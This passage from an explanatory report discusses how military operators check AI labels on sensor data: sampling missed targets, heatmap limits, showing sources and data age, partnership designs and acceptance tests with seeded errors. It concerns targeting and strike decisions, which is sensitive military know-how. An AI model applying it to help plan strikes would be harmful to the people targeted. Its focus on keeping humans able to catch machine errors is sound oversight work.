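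Very rare targets are harder to sample. In the earlier example of labelled vehicles, the software missed five targets among 19,507 unlabelled objects. A random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. Even if reviewers found none, the software could have missed about 57 targets, which would make its hit rate little more than 60% instead of 95%. Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed targets by taking more of the sample from objects that scored just below the threshold, as long as they weight each find correctly in the estimate. They also need to sample objects with very low scores, because the software may wrongly give a very low score to a vehicle that is new to it.

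Sampling the rejected data comes too late to catch a submarine that has already slipped past, but it can show that the threshold is too high before the next one comes. It also requires somebody to keep the rejected data. A remote sensor could store a random selection until a ship collects it, much as the US submarines that South and colleagues describe brought their recordings back for analysis ashore.

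### When a label-only display is defensible

How much a person loses by seeing only a label depends on what they will do with it and what else they know.

| Condition | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Slight or reversible, such as pointing a camera the wrong way | Severe or permanent, such as a strike |
| Object | Its movement or shape settles what it is | Civilians and soldiers use the same kind |
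| Time | The response must start before anyone could look | Waiting costs little |
| Error rates | Recent, from the same sensor, area and weather | From the developer's test images |
| Other evidence | An observer or a different kind of sensor agrees | None, or a second program that used the same image |

Time pressure does not remove the need to meet the other conditions. A label that is right 60% of the time is no more accurate when the operator has only ten seconds to decide. When time is short and the label is doubtful, a reversible action, such as following a vehicle with a drone, is often better. The crew of a ship under missile attack may not have that option, so the case for automation is stronger there than in a headquarters choosing targets on a map.

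The more severe the harm from wrongly accepting a label, the more reliable the label has to be. The 80% threshold in the earlier example rises to 99% if a wrong acceptance does 99 times the harm of a wrong rejection. Independent evidence can raise a label's probability to that level. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and an observer on the ground gives a report that is 25 times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. The odds become 100 to 1, or about 99%. Such evidence is most needed for ambiguous objects, such as a lorry that either soldiers or civilians might be using.

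Without such evidence, confidence in a label has to rest on how accurate earlier labels were, and a good local record takes a long time to build. To show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of labels are right, a unit would need to check about 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes. Conditions can change before it finishes. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) points out that several earlier methods for tracking ships by sound did not allow for background noise that varies over time, so an error rate measured on a quiet night might be badly wrong once it starts to rain. Somebody also has to check the labels against the recordings, the images or the place itself, so a military that gives its operators only labels still has to keep the underlying data and pay other people to examine some of it.

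## Designing and testing displays that keep the evidence in view

Stored sensor data is useless to an operator who can't reach it in time. A display might put a picture beside each label, let the operator trace a track to its sources, or hide the label until the operator has recorded an opinion. Each helps with some mistakes and not others, and a screen that did everything would be too crowded to use.

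### Pictures beside alerts

The simplest design shows the sensor imagery next to the label. An operator who reads "military vehicle" also sees a still picture or short clip, wide enough to include the surroundings, and can switch off any boxes or colouring the software has added. This helps when the label contradicts something visible, such as hay bales sticking out from under a lorry's tarpaulin. It doesn't help with a vehicle that the software failed to mark, because no picture opens for it.

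The camp-protection display by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB shows the officer a grey map of the surroundings on which coloured tracks stand out. When the software picks out a group of people to the east and a fast vehicle to the south, a window of live aerial video opens beside each track. Clicking a window brings up a closer view, the software's confidence and the features that contributed most to its assessment, such as speed and direction.

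The officer then points a ground camera at each, which adds close-up video to the screen. The system suggests asking the local police to lead away the children playing to the east. The vehicle to the south is a truck with people in the back. The software recognises them as armed, and the truck is now heading for the camp, so the system recommends stronger measures.

Two windows fit on a map, but twenty would cover it. The display also relies heavily on clicks to show that the officer has noticed a change. When the truck turns towards the camp, its window blinks red until the officer clicks on it, and the system logs the click. But people also click just to stop the blinking, and investigators could later use the log to blame an officer who never took in the warning. It would be better to record what the officer thought the truck was.

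The evidence is less prominent in an urban scenario from the same white paper, in which AI assistants report to the operator through chat messages. One advises that an enemy armoured vehicle is not a valid target because it has stopped near a school. Another reports that a convoy has passed certain coordinates and become a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves the target. The assistants' reports can include live video, but the scenario doesn't describe what the operator looks at before approving.

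HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB present these displays as schematic screens and report no tests with users, so the scenarios show what designers hope officers will do.

### The whaling boat and explanation heatmaps

The submarine display in the white paper keeps the classifier's uncertainty visible. A red box marks the vessel that the classifier can't clearly identify as civilian or military, and a warning shows the score for each label and the harm that a mistake in either direction could do. When the officer clicks to analyse the vessel, heatmaps open and show that the "military" score comes from the harpoon.

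The officer uses them only to decide where to look, which is sensible, but the white paper doesn't compare this use with anything simpler. An officer who saw an enlarged picture of the whole boat might have spotted the harpoon just as quickly.

It would be risky to treat a heatmap as proof that the label is right. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether heatmaps reveal individual mistakes. The researchers trained two image classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false, depending on the classifier and the site.

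For each finding, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest area / share of the picture that the chest area covers.

If the chest covers 60% of the picture and contains 90% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means the heat is spread evenly. If heatmaps looked more sensible when the findings were correct, correct findings would have higher enrichment than false ones.

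The heatmaps mostly didn't help separate correct findings from false ones. When one of each was picked at random, the more conventional classifier's correct finding had the higher enrichment 48% of the time at the original hospital, which is about chance, and 62% of the time in Hanoi. The classifier's own confidence did better at both, with 65% and 69%. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most about one percentage point, and in Hanoi made it worse. The detector had been trained at the original hospital, where findings with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, and in Hanoi the opposite was true.

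A false finding can have a convincing heatmap because it comes from strong evidence in a plausible place. A harpoon is a long object on the bow of a ship, which is just where a gun would be. For one common type of network, the connection between the heatmap and the score is exact:

sum of the map over all locations = number of locations × (score − a constant).

The score is the sum of the evidence that the heatmap shows across the picture. An officer who treats the label "military" and a heatmap of the bow as two reasons to believe the boat is a warship is counting the same evidence twice, like software that counts a forwarded report as a second report. The formula doesn't cover the classifier in the white paper, but that classifier's heatmaps also come entirely from its own scores.

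Chapagai and colleagues measured the X-ray heatmaps automatically and had no doctors use them, so their study doesn't show whether someone who knows what a harpoon looks like would benefit from a heatmap. On 520 findings at Stanford, the better classifier's heatmap peaked inside the correct area 57.5% of the time, so an operator who looks only at the hottest spot will often be looking in the wrong place. Radiologists pointed inside the correct area 88.8% of the time.

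Heatmaps are better at exposing a classifier that relies on something irrelevant. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which every training picture of a car had a small white square in the top left corner and no picture of a cat did. On test pictures with the square, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, peaked inside it every time. On pictures without the square, it still peaked in that empty corner 92% of the time, while a simpler method did so only 56% of the time. Heat on an empty patch of sky is a good reason to doubt a label, but the operator has to know this.

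People also find heatmaps hard to interpret. *LLEXICORP* (2025), which evaluated a tool for explaining image classifiers to end users, reports that only 61% of responses agreed that the highlighted areas were right. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes the question "why this?" from "why this rather than that?". The officer needs an answer to the second question, which here is why the software chose "patrol boat" over "training ship", or the reverse. Separate heatmaps for the two labels may not answer it, because both may highlight the hull.

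### Sources, confidence, age and enhancement

An operator can check a fused track only if the display gives access to its sources. Clicking the symbol could open a list of the reports behind it, each with its sensor, time, position and margin of error. This would help the operator notice a report attached to the wrong object. On the Vincennes, the "F-14" label beside the airliner probably came from a code that a device picked up at the airport after the airliner had left. A line reading "military code received at Bandar Abbas", next to the aircraft's current position, would have shown the mismatch.

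*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), a report for the Australian defence department, describes Allied IMPACT, a research system that shows users the provenance of its recommendations on demand. In a 2018 exercise, it let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would usually take about 68 people. Someone that busy is unlikely to ask for provenance often, so the most important part should be visible without a click, for example as "2 messages, 1 observation" beside the track. A display can't show source details that an ally removed before passing on a report, or that the operator isn't cleared to see, but it should at least show that a source is missing.

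Showing a classifier's confidence helps operators decide which labels to check first. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the more confident half of a medical classifier's findings, the share that were false fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the site. But many confident findings were still false, and the cut-off score for reporting a finding did not carry over to new hospitals. At the original hospital, one classifier found 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs. With the same cut-off at Stanford, it found one of 121, although it still ranked patients with the condition well above most others. A cut-off for "military vehicle" that engineers set in one country could fail in the same way in another, and operators would see only a map with unusually few vehicles marked.

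A 2022 poster from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab proposes a "competency measure" that combines the usual confidence score with how much training the software has had on the task. This could warn an operator when the software reports 95% confidence about a type of vehicle that rarely appeared in its training data. The warning would still depend on the software detecting that the vehicle was unfamiliar.

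Data age matters most for things that move. If a drone last saw a vehicle four minutes ago and the vehicle can travel at 50 kilometres an hour, it may now be anywhere within 3.3 kilometres of that spot. Many people would read a sharp dot as the vehicle's present position, so a display could draw a circle of that radius and let it grow until a sensor sees the vehicle again. The display must measure age from when the sensor recorded the data. If it measures from when the message arrived, a picture that waited half an hour in a queue will appear new.

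A display could tint the parts of a picture that a model has altered, to help the operator avoid mistaking invented detail for measurement. This works for a small repair, such as a filled-in gap, but the tint would cover the whole of the whaling boat's enlarged bow. In that case, the display would do better to show the original blocks at the same size beside the enhanced picture, so that the officer could see that the "gun" was four grey squares. The marks also have to stay with the picture when somebody pastes it into a briefing, because the commander who reads the briefing can't switch back to the original.

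### Displays that show constraints

Ecological interface design makes a system's constraints visible, so that people can see what is possible, impossible or close to a limit without working it out in their heads. Designers begin with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. For a ship's air defence, the purpose at the top might be to protect the ship without shooting down airliners. The middle levels would cover identifying aircraft and keeping enough time to respond, and the bottom level would cover each aircraft's position, speed and altitude.

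The display then shows how the lower levels bear on the higher ones. The Vincennes's large screen showed a 20-mile-wide air corridor as a line and left out live altitude. An ecological display might have drawn the corridor at its full width and plotted the aircraft's altitude over time. Captain Rogers would have seen that the aircraft was climbing and well inside the corridor, without anyone having to read out numbers.

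Constraints can also expose a wrong label. If the software labels a vehicle "tank" but the vehicle is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour, a speed bar marked with the range that tanks can reach would make the mistake obvious. The method is weaker when a wrong label still fits the constraints. An army lorry and a farm lorry have much the same top speed and use the same roads, and a parked dummy tank violates no physical limit.

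In *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center used an abstraction hierarchy to design a display for fighter pilots who would command several drones. They interviewed air force pilots, observed courses on mission management and built the hierarchy with pilots. The display has a map on one side and summarises each mission plan in three progress bars and a few icons. The bars and icons stay white and grey while everything is within limits and turn yellow or red when something exceeds a limit. Clicking an icon opens details from lower in the hierarchy.

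In a workshop, pilots liked the layout but found the information on risk too detailed. They wanted more information on the map and disliked a schedule written as text. These comments are useful at that stage, but they don't show whether pilots would notice a bad plan. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues plan to revise the display and test it in a flight simulator.

### Separate views and working agreements

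Hiding the label until the operator has recorded a judgement helps catch mistakes that the operator would otherwise explain away. It fails if operators type "vehicle" every time just to reveal the label, or if they defend a hasty first answer. Designers can also make a step compulsory. Allied IMPACT requires the operator to complete nine steps before a weapon release, and one such step could be to record what the latest picture shows. Compulsory steps can also become routine, so it makes sense to save them for important decisions.

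In a partnership design, the human and the software separately judge everything on the screen. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, describes a version in which a naval officer and the software each identify every aircraft and vessel around the ship. The system stores the two sets of identifications separately and compares them. A disagreement can mean that new information has arrived and the officer should look again.

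Suppose there are 1,000 tracks, each either civilian or military, and the officer and the software each misidentify 10%, independently of each other. They will disagree about 180 tracks. The software is wrong about 90 of these and the officer about the other 90, so comparing their answers draws attention to 90 of the software's 100 errors. The other 10 go unnoticed because the officer has made the same mistake. If the officer copies the software's answers, there are no disagreements and all 100 errors go unnoticed. The design by de Greef and Arciszewski doesn't prevent copying, because the software's opinion is always one click away.

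An officer can't examine everything, so the officer and the software need to divide the work. A working agreement sets out in advance which objects and tasks the software handles and how much authority it has over them. The design has four levels.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Advice | Gives its view when the officer asks |
| Consent | Also warns the officer when their views differ |
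| Veto | Acts on its own view and tells the officer, who can intervene |
| System | Takes over the task completely |

An agreement might set the software to "veto" for scheduled airliners and to "consent" for every unidentified aircraft, leaving the latter to the officer. It should also state when responsibility for an object passes between the software and the officer. The officer should take back an airliner that leaves its corridor, since an enemy who knows the agreement could imitate an airliner. The software can intervene as a safeguard if a track is still unidentified when it comes within a critical distance of the ship.

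Eight members of the Dutch navy, four warfare officers and their four assistants, tried the design in a simulated command centre. They worked through 20-minute scenarios that included conventional air and sea warfare as well as smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. They liked the division of work, especially under pressure. Some said they didn't fully agree with the software but accepted and respected its interpretation. Deferring in this way could be healthy teamwork or the beginning of automation bias, depending on how often the software was right.

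*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60% and no negative side effects. The trial compared a version of the software that took over more work when the officers were busy with one that did not. It therefore measured the benefit of shifting work to the software, not of keeping two views.

Supporters of the partnership design argue that it could also protect moral perception, since the software might flag a relevant fact that the officer had missed. The trial did not test this. A suitable test would include scenarios with such facts, for example injured people on the deck of a suspected smuggling boat, and count how often officers noticed them with and without the second view.

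The way the software detects overload creates another problem. De Greef and Arciszewski treat a growing number of disagreements with the software, together with slow reactions, as a sign that the officer is struggling. That may usually be right, but if fog has made the software unreliable, a good officer will disagree with it more often and take longer over each track. The system could then register overload and give more of the work to the software that is making the mistakes. It would be safer to check some of the disputed tracks against another source first.

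### Designing one aid with its users

The design cycle starts with watching people work. The poster from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab gives the example of Smart Sensor, AI software and hardware that would let an uncrewed aircraft carry out surveillance and pass on targeting data by itself. The team met 17 people, including pilots and sensor operators, at an air base in California; 11 from organisations that process intelligence for regional commands; 22 at a Marine Corps base; and 33 at two more air bases. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the team went from a sample intelligence report to a sketch of the screens and then to an interactive mock-up.

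The team asked which tasks people wanted to keep doing by hand and identified features that should make machine errors easier to notice. The poster doesn't describe those features or report whether they helped people catch more errors. That leaves the most important part of the cycle undone, as with the German display for fighter pilots.

For an aid that labels vehicles in drone video, the team might first sit with operators through several shifts, including a busy one and a night shift, and note how long each check takes and what interrupts it. Suppose operators phone the drone's crew to ask for another angle when they doubt a picture. The call is a cross-check, but a new display might remove it because nobody would have listed it as a feature of the old system. To keep the cross-check, the team could add a button that requests a second angle and shows when it will arrive.

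The next step is to set numerical requirements. For example, operators might have to catch more than 80% of wrong labels when the picture is legible, reject fewer than 5% of correct ones, and take no more than 20 seconds on average during normal message traffic. The commander who will use the aid should help set these numbers, because they determine how many mistaken identifications the unit will accept.

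The team can then try paper sketches and rough prototypes on a few operators at a time. Half a dozen people are enough to reveal that everyone mistakes a recorded clip for live video, or that the picture hides the road the vehicle is on. The team fixes the fault and tests again with different recordings.

The acceptance test needs new operators and recordings that the developers have never seen. People who helped with the design know where the mistakes tend to be, and developers who know the test recordings may tune the software to them. The buyer should therefore choose the recordings.

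Acceptance testing also has to be repeatable, because the Smart Sensor design would let users with special permission retrain the software quickly. Retrained software may label more vehicles correctly but make different mistakes, which its operators have not learned to spot. After each retraining, the unit should at least rerun the software on a fixed set of recordings, and repeat the test with operators if the pattern of errors has changed.

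### An acceptance test with seeded errors

In the test, operators judge labelled vehicles, and the testers know which labels are wrong. The wrong labels should be the software's own mistakes and appear about as often as they do in service. If one label in a hundred is wrong, an operator has to judge 1,000 labels to see ten errors. At half a minute each, that takes more than eight hours, so the testers would have to spread the work over several shifts. Raising the error rate to save time would repeat the main weakness of the Canberra study.

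The test set should contain several kinds of mistake, because each tests a different part of the display. A farm lorry labelled as military tests whether users can spot the error in the picture, a label attached to the wrong track tests whether they can trace it back to its sources, and an old position tests whether they can see how old the data is. The set should also include military vehicles that the software failed to mark.

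For the degraded imagery, testers should run the software on recordings made in fog, in poor infrared conditions or over a weak radio link. In service, fog makes the picture worse and the software less accurate at the same time. Blurring a clear video after the software has labelled it would be easier, but it would make only the operator's task harder. When a picture is too poor for anyone to identify the vehicle, the right answer is "cannot tell", and testers should count how many operators guess instead.

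A realistic workload includes the messages, interruptions and deadlines of the real job. An artificial side task can spoil the test. In a simulation of missile control, Cummings used instant messages to measure how busy people were, and some participants concentrated on the messages at the expense of the missiles. Changing the number of objects people monitor is often a better way to vary the workload. In another experiment that de Greef and Arciszewski describe, students monitored 9, 19 or 34 aircraft and ships, with more hostile ones in the busier scenarios, and reported a clear increase in workload at each step.

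Testers should record how many machine errors operators catch, how many correct labels they reject, how long they take and how often they open the evidence. The table gives invented results for two displays, each tested on 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. Both displays let the operator open a clip, but only one also shows a still picture beside the label.

| Measure | Clip only | Still picture and clip |
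|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels caught, out of 100 | 25 | 60 |
| Correct labels rejected, out of 900 | 18 | 90 |
| Average decision time | 6 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Clips opened for wrong labels, out of 100 | 30 | 45 |

Adding the still picture prevents 35 wrong acceptances (40 instead of 75) but causes 72 extra wrong rejections, which raises total mistakes from 93 to 130. The picture is therefore worth having if a wrong acceptance does more than about twice the harm of a wrong rejection. At these speeds, checking 1,000 labels takes just over three hours with the picture and 100 minutes without it, so a unit that doesn't have the extra time would have to check fewer objects or find more people.

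The last row helps explain why operators miss errors. With the clip-only display, they opened 30 clips of wrongly labelled vehicles. If all 25 errors they caught were among those 30, they read the clips well but seldom opened them, and the designers should make the evidence easier to reach. If they had opened 90 clips and still caught only 25 errors, easier access would change little, and they would need better pictures, more time or more training.

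The pass mark should be higher than the catch rate the test is meant to demonstrate, because operators can score well by luck. To show that operators catch more than 80% of wrong labels, testers could require 87 catches out of 100. Operators whose true rate was only 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, and operators whose true rate was 90% would pass about 88% of the time. These figures assume that each decision is independent. If every operator judges ten wrong labels and decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 190 decisions to give as much information as 100 independent ones. That takes 19 operators, who would have to catch about 166 of the 190 wrong labels. Testers should also report results separately for clear and degraded pictures, since a good average could hide very poor results in fog.

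Asking operators whether they trust the display can't replace any of this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated heatmaps on whether they gave enough information and made the students trust the classification. Such ratings can help a designer choose between two versions of a heatmap, but a display that made operators trust wrong labels would also get high ratings for trust.

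The test should include a group that sees only the labels, which the Canberra and West Point studies lacked. Comparing the groups would show how many more errors people catch when they can also see the pictures. It would also show how much accuracy a unit loses by using a label-only display where it meets the conditions for one.

### Keeping the skill of reading sensor data

An operator who used to identify 200 vehicles a day from video might open only 20 clips a day once an aid supplies the labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the operator opens clips at random, they will come across a wrong label about once a week. That is too little practice to stay good at recognising mistakes, so a test passed on the day the aid arrived may no longer reflect an operator's skill a year later.

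Working agreements that give the software every easy object can make this worse, because operators see only the difficult ones and get less practice with ordinary traffic. They may find it harder to notice when something is out of place. A unit could leave a random share of the easy objects to its operators, even though the software would be faster.

Gaetjens and colleagues recommend that the Australian military develop education and training for operators, commanders and the people who build AI systems. Operators need regular practice with the labels switched off, which lessons on how neural networks work cannot replace. In a weekly session, they might identify 50 recorded vehicles from video alone, then see the software's label and the verified answer for each. They need the verified answer because operators who learn only whether they agreed with the software will learn to copy its mistakes.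 The recordings should include fog, decoys and vehicles that the software often gets wrong.

Operators can do some practice during routine work, but planting false targets in a live system would be dangerous if anyone could act on them. The system should stop these targets from leaving the operator's screen and identify them as false as soon as the operator has decided. During an operation that might lead to strikes, it would be safer to practise with recordings on a separate screen.

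Units can measure operators' skill by repeating a short version of the acceptance test every few months, once with the aid and once without it. If operators catch fewer wrong labels than before, they need more practice. If their results fall without the aid but hold steady with it, they have come to depend on it and will struggle when it fails, for instance because an enemy jams the link that carries the labels.
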